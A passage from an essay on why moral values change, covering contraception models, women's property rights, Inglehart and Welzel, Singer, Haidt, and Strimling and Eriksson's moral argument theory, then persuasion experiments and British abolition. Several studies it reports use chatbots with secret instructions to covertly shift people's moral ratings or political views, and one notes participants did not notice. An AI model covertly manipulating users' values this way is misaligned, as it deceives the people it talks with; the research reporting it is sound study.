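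In the simulation, as the risk of pregnancy falls, the number of young women close to choosing premarital sex rises for a while, so parents have more to gain by discouraging it. For decades this roughly offsets the effect of the lower risk, and the amount of moral teaching stays level until the 1980s, then drops steeply. A fairly steady improvement in contraception can therefore produce what looks like a sudden change in morals.

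Churches and governments, which often had to support unmarried mothers and abandoned children, helped parents discourage premarital sex. Between 1710 and 1750, 69% of all criminal cases in New Haven were for premarital sex. Money was plainly one reason for the severity. In eighteenth-century Ireland, parishes employed women known as lifters to collect abandoned babies in secret and leave them in another parish, which would then have to pay for their care. One lifter moved 27 babies in a year, and seven died in her care. From the 1960s, as contraception improved, American and European lawmakers and judges removed most of the legal disadvantages of children born outside marriage, and some Protestant churches softened their teaching.

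The model predicts that premarital sex rose from 26% to 64% over the century. The direction is right, but the starting figure is much too high. Adding a church that discourages premarital sex lowers it to 17%, still nearly three times the real figure. The match for 2000 is weak evidence, because Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues chose the model's parameters to fit American data from around that year. They also treat the share of each generation that had premarital sex as the share that approves of it, rather than modeling opinion separately. Opinion lags behind behavior in the model because older generations are still alive. The model shows that less risky sex could have changed morals on roughly this scale, but it does not rule out other causes.

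Some of what the model counts as technology may have involved persuasion. The pill made little difference to teenagers because few of them used it. More of the fall in pregnancy risk came from the share of teenagers using any contraception, which doubled from 40% to 80%. Better information from birth control clinics, doctors and schools may have caused this increase. Somebody had to open those clinics and convince others that unmarried girls should be taught about birth control.

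### What husbands stood to gain

Women's legal rights are harder to explain by incentives, because the men who had to grant them seemed to benefit from withholding them. Under the common law of England and the United States, a husband controlled his wife's property and earnings. Legislators were all men and answered to male voters, yet they gave up much of this control during the nineteenth century, decades before most women could vote. The economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt ask why in *Women's Liberation: What's in It for Men?* (2009).

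Doepke and Tertilt argue that a man's interests as a husband differ from his interests as a father. He would like his own wife to have no rights, since that gives him the last word at home. But his daughter will be another man's wife, and he wants her to be treated well. They also assume that mothers with more say in a marriage ensure that more is spent on children's education, so every father has some interest in the rights of other men's wives. A husband would not give up his power alone, but he might vote for a law that bound all husbands if he expected to gain more as a father than he lost as a husband.

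Men have always had daughters, so a father's affection cannot by itself explain why the law changed when it did. Doepke and Tertilt attribute the timing to technology. When children needed little schooling, men lost more than they gained by sharing power with women. As industry came to reward education, the gains came to outweigh the losses. This would explain how a powerful group could come to favour its own loss of power, but the model covers only what men had reason to want and leaves open how many of them saw the matter that way. It also leaves a role for reformers, since a man who has never thought of his daughter as somebody's future wife, with no property of her own, may need another person to point it out.

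### Security and the use of freedom

Political scientists have put more weight on how secure people feel. From the 1970s, Ronald Inglehart explained changing values in rich countries with two hypotheses. According to the scarcity hypothesis, people give priority to whatever is in short supply. Someone who fears hunger or war wants order and a steady income, while someone who has always had both cares more about free speech and having a say. According to the socialisation hypothesis, people form their basic values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. If only the scarcity hypothesis were true, people's priorities would change with the economy. If both are true, a generation that grew up safe should keep its priorities through a recession, and a generation that grew up hungry should still worry about money after it becomes rich.

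Christian Welzel developed this into a theory of emancipative values, which surveys measure as support for personal freedom, gender equality, tolerance and a public say in decisions. He argues that people get little benefit from freedoms they cannot use. The right to choose an occupation does little for someone who must farm the family plot or starve. As people live longer, go to school and earn more, they have more options, and guarantees of freedom become more useful to them. They then come to value those guarantees, because people generally value what helps them to live well. Welzel calls this climbing the "utility ladder of freedoms".

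One objection to Welzel's theory is that people with hardly any options, such as enslaved rebels, have risked their lives for freedom. Welzel can answer that his theory is about freedom for everybody, including people one dislikes. Wanting freedom for oneself takes no special conditions, but supporting it for others is easier when they support it in return. Welzel thinks this mutual support is more likely when most people in a society have options they want to protect.

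In *Emancipating Sexuality*, Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel (2015) applied the theory to sexual norms, using World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2008. They scored people's acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce from 0 to 1. Country averages ranged from 0.03 in Bangladesh to 0.80 in Sweden. They compared these scores with an index of life opportunities that combines life expectancy, small families, schooling, income equality and national income per person.

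Acceptance was higher where people had more opportunities, and it rose faster where opportunities grew faster. Of the 50 societies with surveys at least ten years apart, 37 became clearly more accepting and 5 clearly less so. Among eleven rich countries with surveys in both 1981 and the latest round, the average score rose by 0.20, twice as much as support for gender equality. Extending civil and political rights was not associated with a rise in acceptance, although the countries with the most rights were among the most accepting. On this evidence, giving people rights does not by itself make them more tolerant of one another, at least within a couple of decades.

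Opportunity seems to affect sexual norms mainly by weakening religion. When Alexander and colleagues accounted for how secular each society was, the link between opportunities and acceptance fell from 0.21 to 0.05, which they could not distinguish from zero. They reason that where many children die young, large families and male control over women help family lines survive, and that religions have upheld both while consoling people whose lives are hard. As lives become longer and more comfortable, people need the old rules and the consolation less, but they give up the rules only if they also become less religious. Spain, for example, came to offer far more opportunities and became much less religious and much more accepting.

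The figures are also compatible with other explanations. Some people may leave a church because they already disagree with its teaching on divorce or homosexuality. Small families count towards the index of opportunities, but they could be a result of relaxed sexual norms as well as a cause. Alexander and colleagues did find that the secularism of a generation's early years predicts its later acceptance, and found no effect in the other direction, but they acknowledge that they never observed the same people changing their minds. If they are right about religion, prosperity affects sexual morals indirectly, through beliefs about God and church authority that people argue about.

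People also respond to their surroundings more than to their own circumstances. An increase in a whole society's secularism raises a person's acceptance about two and a half times as much as the same increase in that person's own secularism. Welzel reads this as evidence that options must be widely shared before people will support freedom for everyone. It could equally mean that people copy their neighbours or are persuaded by them.

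### Cases that do not fit

Several oil producers are rich but have restrictive norms, which suggests that wealth and security are not enough to liberalise a society. The political scientist Michael Ross's explanation, as Alesina and colleagues summarise it, is that oil exports push up the value of a country's currency, which makes its other exports expensive abroad. Light manufacturing then declines, and with it the kind of factory work that has drawn many women into paid employment. So a country can grow rich without more women entering paid work. This agrees with Ranalli's criticism of Morris, that energy affects values through the way people organise their work.

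Living standards in England rose considerably between 1600 and 1900, but according to Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues this had no effect on premarital sex, which became much more common only when contraception improved. There were no surveys in the earlier centuries, so the evidence for them consists largely of births outside marriage. Still, it suggests that higher living standards do not weaken a rule while breaking it remains as dangerous as before.

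In nineteenth-century France, incentives changed without any new technology. The Civil Code of 1804 made it easier for men to father a child and leave, because it stopped the authorities from inquiring who the father was. At about the same time, the government told hospitals to accept abandoned babies. By 1816 about 40% of births in Paris were outside marriage, though many of the mothers had come from elsewhere to give birth unnoticed. Mothers abandoned more than half of the children born outside marriage. These figures measure what people did rather than what they approved of, so they are better evidence that incentives change conduct than that incentives change values.

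East Asia fits the theory about religion poorly. People in China and Vietnam are very secular but not at all permissive, and those in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are less permissive than their secularism would suggest. Alexander and colleagues argue that Confucian tradition upheld the family without relying much on religion, so the old norms lose less support when religion declines. This is plausible, but they added the explanation after seeing the exception. It implies that a norm depends on whatever authority people accept for it, which need not be religious. In Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, life opportunities improved least, religion revived and acceptance did not grow. This fits the theory, although the end of official atheism might have revived religion even in a booming economy.

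Another puzzle is why beliefs about women's work have lasted for generations after the plough fell out of use, while the stigma on premarital sex faded within decades of better contraception. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ask why people dropped sexual prohibitions so quickly but kept religious rules about food. They suggest that the urge to break the sexual rules is strong, and that contraception lets people break them in private. The same reasoning could explain the contrast with work, since a norm should last longer if breaking it takes the cooperation of people who still believe in it. A couple can use a condom without anyone's permission, but a woman who wants a job needs an employer willing to hire her, and often a husband willing to put up with it.

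Even so, beliefs about women's work can change fast. Europeans ploughed for centuries, and the United States inherited the practice, yet the share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25% to 46% between 1950 and 1970. The plough's effect on differences between countries was about as large in the 1950s and 1960s as in 2000. Plough heritage can therefore explain why a smaller share of women work in one country than in another, but very little of the change over time in both.

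The surveys of sexual norms have the same pattern. In the eleven rich countries, people born later were more accepting than people born earlier, as Inglehart's socialisation hypothesis predicts. But every generation also became more accepting as it grew older, and the gaps between generations stayed about the same. Childhood conditions cannot explain why a woman born in 1930 was more tolerant at 75 than at 50. She may have felt more secure by then, seen that the old rules no longer protected anyone, or been persuaded by someone else. None of these studies measured what people said to one another.

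## How moral arguments spread through a population

A moral argument can change people's conduct only if it puts some pressure on those who would rather ignore it. Philosophers have often attributed that pressure to the demand for consistency. A farmer who complains that a merchant cheated him is appealing to a rule against cheating, and his neighbours may then ask why he waters down the milk he sells. He has to accept that the rule applies to him too, or explain why his case is different.

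### From the tribe to everyone

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer based a theory of moral progress on the need for people who live in groups to justify their conduct to one another. Because "it suits me" will not convince anyone else, they look for reasons that any member of the group could accept, and from that standpoint one person's interests count for no more than another's. For a long time, people applied this reasoning only within their own group. Singer cites a Greek tombstone from the fifth century BC that praises a man for killing seven enemies and also for bringing sorrow to nobody on earth. Plato widened the group by arguing that Greeks should not enslave other Greeks, but he still excluded everyone else.

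Singer raises the objection that people who only have to justify their conduct to their own group can ignore outsiders, and that the group will often do better if they do. He replies by comparing reasoning to an escalator. Someone who steps on meaning to travel a few metres may find it hard to get off before the top. Once people accept that their own interests do not matter more just because they are their own, they can see that the same is true of their group's interests.

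One of Singer's historical examples is inheritance. In many parts of Europe foreigners could not inherit property, and if a German who owned land in France died, the land was forfeit. The French National Assembly abolished this rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Within a few years the Code Napoléon limited the reform to citizens of countries that gave foreigners the same rights, and in 1819 France dropped that limit too. England did not give foreigners equal rights to inherit until 1870. Singer treats the French reform as a victory of reason over narrow loyalties, but a country that wanted foreign merchants and investors would have had a reason to pass the same law. The eighty years between the French and English reforms also suggest that the moral progress Singer attributes to reason can stall for a long time.

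Singer's other example comes from *An American Dilemma*, a study of race in the United States that the economist Gunnar Myrdal published in 1944, well before the successes of the civil rights movement. Myrdal observed that when people rationalise their conduct, others question it. In these disputes somebody regularly appeals to values that cover all human beings, because every group in society shares those values and they have the most prestige. Unlike the escalator, this account gives a reason why one kind of argument should win more often than another. An appeal to what everyone already accepts has a larger audience than an appeal to the special claims of one group.

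The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe how the demand for consistency might work in a single mind. One of their examples is Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who collapsed, snow-blind and near death, at a family's door during the German occupation. The mother admired him but concluded that they had to hand him over, because the Germans would kill them all if they found him. Her son Marius then asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one at their door. She could not bear the thought of that family giving Marius up, and she could find no relevant difference between him and Jan, so the family decided to help Jan.

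Campbell and Kumar call this moral consistency reasoning. A person reacts quickly to one case, then notices that she reacts differently to a similar-looking one. She searches for a difference between the cases that seems to her to justify this. If she finds none, the inconsistency bothers her, and she revises whichever reaction she holds less firmly. Singer's best-known argument works this way. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown in a pond to save a new suit, so he asks them why they may spend the price of a suit on luxuries when it could feed a starving child abroad. Some answer that the passerby at the pond is the only one who can help, so Singer adds other bystanders who do nothing and asks whether that makes it acceptable to walk on.

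Consistency alone does not settle which reaction a person should revise. Marius's mother could have said that she would expect the family in Oslo to give him up too. She might also have seen the cases as different if Jan had been a foreigner. People who have to treat like cases alike can decide that the cases differ, and defenders of slavery and male authority could usually find differences to cite. Singer and Campbell describe a real pressure on people to change their judgement or find a new excuse. This pressure widens the circle of moral concern only when the excuses become harder to believe, and neither writer explains when that will happen.

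### Reasons after the fact

In 2001, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed social intuitionism, a theory that gives moral reasoning a much smaller role. He argued that people usually reach a moral judgement through a quick feeling of approval or disgust, then look for reasons to defend it. His best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding. People hear about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with contraception and without harm to either. Many say it was wrong and give reasons the story has already ruled out, such as the risk of a deformed child. When they run out of reasons, they usually stick to their judgement.

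The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* adds that people's judgements about imaginary cases, even those of professional philosophers, can depend on the order in which they hear the cases. If moral judgements are this easily swayed, and people come up with reasons for them afterwards, it would be naive to assume that a society's stated reasons for abandoning a practice caused it to do so.

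However, Haidt's theory leaves more room for argument than people often think. He thought people rarely reason their way out of a judgement alone, but can give each other new intuitions by talking. Marius did something like this when he got his mother to imagine him at a stranger's door. Haidt and Campbell therefore disagree mainly about how often reasons change minds, and even rare changes may be enough to explain how values shift across a whole population.

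### A small imbalance

Pontus Strimling and Kimmo Eriksson developed moral argument theory with others at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm to explain how occasional persuasion could move a whole society in one direction. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory in full. The theory uses a classification of moral arguments from Haidt and other psychologists. Individualizing arguments appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, for example "we should not be cruel". Binding arguments appeal to loyalty, authority or purity, for example "we should conform to the traditions of society".

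The theory assumes that nearly everyone finds individualizing arguments relevant, but only some people find binding arguments relevant. Strimling and colleagues call people who respond to both kinds moral conservatives, and people who respond only to individualizing arguments moral liberals. These labels describe what people find persuasive, which may not match how they vote. The theory also assumes that people sometimes hear arguments for views they do not hold and occasionally change their minds, and that only certain arguments can credibly support a given opinion. For instance, people usually defend gay marriage on grounds of fairness and liberty, and oppose it on grounds of purity and authority. An opinion has the "argument advantage" if individualizing arguments support it better than they support the opposing opinion.

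In the mathematical version, time passes in steps. L is the share of liberals who hold the advantaged opinion at a given step, and C is the share of conservatives who do. If liberals make up a share q of the population, the share of all people who hold the opinion is

P = qL + (1 − q)C.

At each step a person has a small chance, d, of hearing an argument for the opinion of somebody chosen at random. If that opinion differs from her own, she may switch. A conservative switches with probability s in either direction. A liberal switches to the advantaged opinion with probability s, but away from it with the lower probability (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the argument advantage, from just above 0 up to 1. The changes over one step are then

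change in L = d[s(1 − L)P − (1 − a)sL(1 − P)]

change in C = d[s(1 − C)P − sC(1 − P)] = dsq(L − C).

In each bracket, the part before the minus sign represents people who take up the advantaged opinion, and the part after it represents people who give it up. In the shorter form of the second equation, conservatives move towards whatever liberals think, at a speed that depends on how many liberals there are.

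In an invented example, a population has a million liberals and a million conservatives (q = 0.5), and half of each group holds the advantaged opinion. The other values are d = 0.2, s = 0.5 and a = 0.4. Of the 500,000 liberals who don't hold the opinion, 100,000 hear an argument, 50,000 of them hear one for the opinion, and half of those, 25,000, adopt it. Among the liberals who already hold the opinion, 50,000 hear an argument against it, and each has only a 0.3 chance of giving it up, so 15,000 do. The number of liberals who hold the opinion rises by 10,000. Among conservatives, 25,000 people switch each way, so the number of holders stays the same.

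At the second step, 50.5% of the population holds the advantaged opinion, so conservatives hear it defended slightly more often than attacked. About 25,250 of them take it up and 24,750 give it up, a net gain of 500. The opinion also gains about another 9,600 supporters among liberals.

| | Liberals who hold the opinion | Conservatives who hold it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
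| After one step | 51% | 50% | 50.5% |
| After two steps | 51.96% | 50.05% | 51.0% |

Conservatives follow because the people around them have changed, even though binding and individualizing arguments still persuade them equally well. In a population with no liberals (q = 0), the balance of opinion would never change. A larger argument advantage or a larger share of liberals speeds up the change.

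In this model, a lasting difference in what people find persuasive is enough to change values, and the change continues until everyone holds the advantaged opinion. This can happen without new technology or new arguments, and without anyone becoming richer or safer. The materialist theories discussed so far, by contrast, all require some change in conditions.

Strimling and Eriksson's model also gives less reason than Singer's theory to think that the winning side is right. Singer thinks any rational being could come to see that its own interests are no more important than anyone else's. In the model, an opinion wins because its supporters' arguments work on more people. If nearly everyone responded to appeals to purity and only some people cared about harm, the same model would predict that public opinion moves in the opposite direction.

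A theory that requires no change in conditions has trouble explaining why values began to change when they did. If people have always cared about harm and fairness, the process should have finished thousands of years ago. In the model, opinions that start with very few supporters spread slowly because few people hear them defended, but this delay could hardly have lasted for all of recorded history. Something probably made people more likely to hear arguments, as printing, schooling or freedom of speech could have, or increased the share of people who respond mainly to individualizing arguments. It might also have changed which arguments people accepted as support for an opinion. Morris's farmers thought unequal treatment was fair, so the modern fairness argument for equality would not have persuaded them. In each case, argument would be the proximate cause of the change, and material conditions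 could still be the ultimate cause.

### Testing the theory on surveys

The group first tested the theory in 2019 against 44 years of American polling on moral questions. It asked people to judge which kinds of argument supported each position. It then predicted that positions with better support from harm and fairness would be more popular among liberals and would gain ground among both liberals and conservatives, with faster gains for better-supported positions. The predictions were highly accurate. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, repeated part of the test with 27 questions from a different American survey. The correlation between argument advantage and the speed of change was 0.61, where 1 would be perfect.

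To keep people from simply crediting their own side with the best arguments, the researchers ask each person which arguments could support her own position and which could support the opposite one. Liberals and conservatives give very similar answers. When Eriksson and colleagues calculated the argument advantages separately from each group's answers, the two sets correlated at 0.92.

Strimling and colleagues then extended the test to the rest of the world. They collected every moral question that two large international survey programmes had asked more than once, which gave them 33 questions and 94 societies, with data from the 1980s onwards. To measure argument advantage, they recruited 628 Americans and 337 Greeks to rate how well different arguments applied to each side of a question. The two groups' ratings agreed almost perfectly. An opinion's argument advantage is the average rating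 of the harm, fairness and liberty arguments for it, minus the average for the opposite opinion. The view that homosexuality can be justified has the highest advantage, 0.57, while the view that lying can be justified has an advantage of only 0.01.

For 48 of the societies, Strimling and colleagues also had questionnaire data on how much people rely on each kind of moral concern. They used the gap between individualizing and binding concerns as a proxy for the share of liberals. All five of their predictions held, though some had stronger support than others.

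| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Norms change in similar ways in different societies | Correlations of 0.57 to 0.95 between halves of the sample, over 300 random splits |
| The pattern of change is stable over time | Correlation of 0.66 between earlier and later periods (25 questions) |
| Opinions with a larger argument advantage gain faster | Correlations of 0.87 (10 questions) and 0.54 (15 questions) in the planned tests, and 0.63 with all the data |
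| More liberal societies had already moved further when the surveys began | Clearly supported |
| More liberal societies then kept changing faster | Supported, but with a wide margin of error |

A correlation of 0.63 means that argument advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation in how fast opinions changed, which is a lot for a theory that leaves out economics, law, religion and war. But 16 of the 33 questions are about sex, marriage, abortion or the roles of men and women. Rival explanations are strongest in this area, where contraception and growing security could also have loosened some norms. Several of the 16 are also versions of the same question from different surveys, so the full set amounts to fewer than 33 independent tests.

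The theory fails most clearly on immigrants' rights. Individualizing arguments strongly favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, with an advantage of 0.47, yet support for this fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people worried more about the social and economic effects as immigration grew, and that the theory does not account for changing circumstances. Their explanation is reasonable, but the decline is also a problem for Singer, who used rights for foreigners as an example of the widening circle. In a less noticed failure of the theory, people in 35 countries became slightly more likely to say that parents may beat their children, although arguments about harm and fairness plainly favour the child.

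The argument ratings are also recent, so an opinion might seem easier to defend in terms of fairness today because its supporters won and taught everyone the argument. Younger and older people rate the arguments alike, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. According to Eriksson and colleagues, argument advantage has also predicted how opinion would change from one wave of an American survey to the next, which is harder to explain as hindsight.

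The surveys show that changes of this kind are fast enough to matter. Over ten years, the ratio of people who accept homosexuality to people who do not rose by a factor of 1.9. At that pace, an opinion would go from 1% support to 99% in about 140 years. Support for traditional gender roles fell more slowly, at a pace that would take about 240 years to go from 99% to 1%. Selection among societies would take several times as long, even if some societies had a large growth advantage over others.

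### Whether prosperity could leave the same traces

Ronald Inglehart's theory offers another reading of the same surveys. It holds that people who grow up secure care less about order and more about freedom. Strimling and colleagues accept that this shift amounts to growing moral liberalism, and they cite studies in which people who grew up in stable, safe conditions relied more on individualizing concerns. If so, prosperity would raise q, the share of liberals, which would help arguments spread faster in richer societies.

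Prosperity alone might also change a population's values, without any argument. Suppose a woman weighs liberty against tradition when she thinks about divorce. If a secure upbringing has made tradition matter less to her than it did to her mother, she will be more accepting of divorce even if nobody has argued with her about it. Her view of lying will hardly differ from her mother's, because individualizing arguments do not favour either side. When many people change in this way, opinions with a large argument advantage will gain the most support, and their gains will be largest where people have become most liberal. These are also the main findings that moral argument theory predicts.

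Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether opinions keep changing while people's reliance on harm, fairness, authority and purity stays the same. Strimling and colleagues assume that this reliance is fairly stable over a few decades, but they did not track it, so they cannot rule out that it changed and caused opinions to change. They are right that Inglehart's followers have not predicted how fast opinion will change on each issue. But anyone who holds Inglehart's view could now use the argument ratings to make much the same predictions.

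Evidence about conversation slightly favors persuasion. Eriksson and colleagues compared Americans who often discuss politics with those who rarely do. Among liberals, those who discussed politics one standard deviation more often than average had 13% higher odds of holding the advantaged opinion, after adjusting for education, age, sex, ethnicity and news media use. The difference was larger on issues with a larger argument advantage. Frequent discussion made little difference among conservatives, which the model predicts because they find both sides' arguments relevant.

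A theory in which security changes people's priorities in private does not predict this pattern. But the effect is modest, and the surveys recorded how much each person talked only once. Causation could also run the other way, if liberals with firm views on moral issues enjoy talking about them more. That would not obviously explain why the link is stronger on issues with a larger argument advantage, but a study that followed the same people over several years would be a much better test.

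### Persuading one person at a time

Experiments can show more directly whether arguments change minds. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested the assumption the whole model depends on. The study asked 375 Americans about their values and politics, then about nine issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage. Participants then read brief arguments that appealed either to care and fairness or to loyalty, authority and respect for tradition. The care and fairness arguments moved both liberals and conservatives, whereas the others moved only conservatives. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, people's values, rather than their political affiliation, determined which arguments worked on them.

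This is the imbalance the model depends on, at least among Americans who have just read an argument. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that similar earlier experiments had mixed results. They also accept that dividing people into two types is too simple, since liberals can treat some things as sacred and may use binding arguments when judging somebody they dislike.

Few experiments have followed people from a moral argument to what they do afterwards. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer managed it with students in four large philosophy classes at an American university. Some students read and discussed an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the others did the same for charitable giving. Afterwards 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Receipts from campus restaurants,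 available for 495 students, show that the share of meals containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the other. (The figures leave out purchases under $4.99.)

These students had no new incentive to avoid meat, and the restaurants sold the same food as before, so the classes probably caused the difference. The study can't show which part of the teaching worked, because students could also watch a related video and they talked to classmates who might have disapproved of eating meat. Opinions also changed more than conduct, since most of the students who came to think factory farming wrong must still have bought meat at least sometimes.

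Chatbots have made this kind of research much easier, because one system can follow the same instructions in thousands of conversations. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

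Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other four acts hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them.

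The chatbot may not have caused all of the change in ratings. It always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them, because some were extreme by chance. The acts in the neutral conversations already had average ratings near the middle, so their stability does little to rule out this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out, but the study would have been more convincing if the chatbot had sometimes pushed people away from the middle. If the result holds, it complicates moral argument theory, because a skilful persuader could apparently make the same person stricter about one act and more lenient about another. But the theory requires only that such pushes do not cancel out across a whole society.

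A much larger experiment suggests that open argument matters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

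The comparison partly reflects how much people discussed the issue, since they may seldom bring up economic policy with a chatbot. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. But the amount of discussion matters in ordinary life too, since people cannot be argued out of a view without spending time on the argument, and most spend their time on other things. In the model, d may be very small even in a society full of arguments. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a similar point about AI systems, which have out-persuaded human experts in studies but have had no visible effect on politics.

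Most of the effect of a single conversation also wears off. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and people, including champion debaters, argue for British policies in text conversations of about 14 minutes. They questioned 2,782 of the participants again after 5 to 10 months. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

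Even with fading on this scale, persuasion could explain the changes in the surveys, because values moved slowly. Acceptance of abortion, for example, grew at a rate that would take an evenly divided public from 50% to 56% in ten years, a lasting net gain of less than one percentage point a year. If each person had one serious conversation a year and kept even a small part of its effect, the total could match the surveys, provided that arguments for the other side had a smaller lasting effect. No experiment has yet shown that they do. Many other causes could also produce a change this small.

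Argument may also work by making people less sure of their views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their views on housing, immigration and economic policy for up to 21 days, but that the same systems could not increase it. A model omits this effect if it only tracks whether people hold an opinion. Someone who has lost confidence in a view may drop it later for an unrelated reason, such as changing jobs or learning that a nephew is gay, and neither that person nor survey researchers would then attribute the change to the argument.

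### A change of opinion and a change of values

An opinion about policy combines a value with beliefs about facts, so a shift of 21 points after one conversation may not reflect a change in values. Two people who both want the poor to have decent homes may disagree about rent control because one of them thinks it discourages building. If the other reads convincing figures and changes her mind about the policy, her view of what is right or fair has not changed.

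Facts seem to account for much of the persuasion in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation almost perfectly predicted how persuasive it was, and that the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Conversations that relied on stories or on the other person's values were no more persuasive than those that relied on information. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested the effect of facts more directly, using an AI system to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Belief fell by about 12 points on average when the system could cite facts, and by about 4 points when it could not. False claims can also change opinions by giving people reasons of a sort, but the change would probably not last once people learned the claims were false.

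A change of values should also carry over to cases that nobody discussed. If the participants in Hong Kong had become stricter about favouritism, they should have judged a new case of it more harshly, but Teng and colleagues only asked them about the same acts again. Values also show in what people enforce and do. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer, although it was only instructed to change their ratings of immorality. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI system raised much more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but neither had a detectable effect on the same people's giving when they had another chance to donate about four and a half months later. By these standards, the classroom study comes closest to showing a change of values, because the students' purchases changed along with their opinions.

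Even there, the line between facts and values is hard to draw. A student who reads about factory farms learns how they treat hens, and whether she stops eating eggs depends partly on how much she already cared about suffering. In Singer's theory, people widen the circle of moral concern by applying a principle they already accept to cases they had overlooked, and new facts can bring such cases to their attention. In the surveys behind moral argument theory, respondents say whether acts such as divorce or homosexuality can be justified. Their answers are closer to values than opinions about rent control are, but they can still depend on beliefs about consequences. Someone who has always judged such acts by the harm they do may have become more accepting of divorce only because she no longer believes it ruins children's lives.

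## The abolition of British slavery as a test case

Both kinds of explanation seem to fit the abolition of British slavery, which is partly why historians have argued over it for so long. In the 1780s British merchants ran a profitable slave trade that most of their countrymen took for granted. By 1838 Parliament had ended both the trade and slavery in the Caribbean colonies. A materialist can point out that Britain was the first country to industrialise, and that abolition came while it was doing so. Those who believe in the power of argument can cite fifty years of campaigning and the money Britain seems to have lost by abolition.

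*Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) traces the British campaign against slavery to the Quakers, a Protestant sect that petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783 without success. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society in London to end the trade, though not yet slavery. Thomas Clarkson, who was in his twenties, devoted his life to the campaign, and William Wilberforce led it in Parliament. In 1788 about 11,000 people in Manchester, a fifth of the town, signed a petition. The House of Commons passed a measure against the trade in 1792, but the House of Lords blocked it, and the French Revolution then turned many Britons against reform of any kind.

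Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807. Most abolitionists expected slavery to decline without new captives. When it did not, they campaigned in 1823 for better treatment of slaves and from 1830 for their freedom. By 1833 about a fifth of British men over fifteen had signed a petition against slavery. The Slavery Abolition Act of that year covered some 800,000 people, but most of them had to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. The owners received £20 million in compensation, about 5% of Britain's GDP.

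### Economic explanations

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. He thought that profits from the slave trade had helped finance early industry, but that the British sugar islands declined after American independence as new producers entered the market. The islands then survived only because of duties and subsidies that made sugar more expensive in Britain. Manufacturers who wanted free trade saw the planters' protected market as an obstacle and turned against the system that had helped make them rich. Walvin's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* describes a general consensus this century that Britain acted for economic reasons, and traces it to Williams.

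Morris argues that higher wages made forced labour unnecessary. That may be true of British mills, but the slaves worked on Caribbean sugar plantations, where free workers did not readily replace them. The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that planters had predicted free labour would get nothing done there and "turned out to be largely right". Industry even made slaves more valuable in some places, because Lancashire's mills bought their cotton from plantations in the American South.

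The historian Thomas Haskell argued in 1985 that markets changed people's sense of what they were responsible for. People feel guilty only about misfortunes they could do something about by familiar means. A merchant who contracts to deliver goods in Jamaica next spring has to keep promises to strangers and think about distant consequences. As more people learned to do this, Haskell thought, the suffering of a slave in Jamaica began to seem like something they could affect and should therefore try to stop. On this account, capitalism contributed to abolition even if slavery was as profitable as ever.

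Haskell's argument has difficulty accounting for merchants, who had more practice than anyone in planning across oceans, since many of them used it to trade in slaves. Figueroa and Fouka's data on Parliament in 1833 present the same problem. About 30% of merchant MPs had links to slave ownership, and merchant MPs as a whole were no more likely than other MPs to vote with the antislavery side. Haskell could reply that markets made humanitarian feeling possible without making it universal, but that would not explain why some traders acquired it and others did not.

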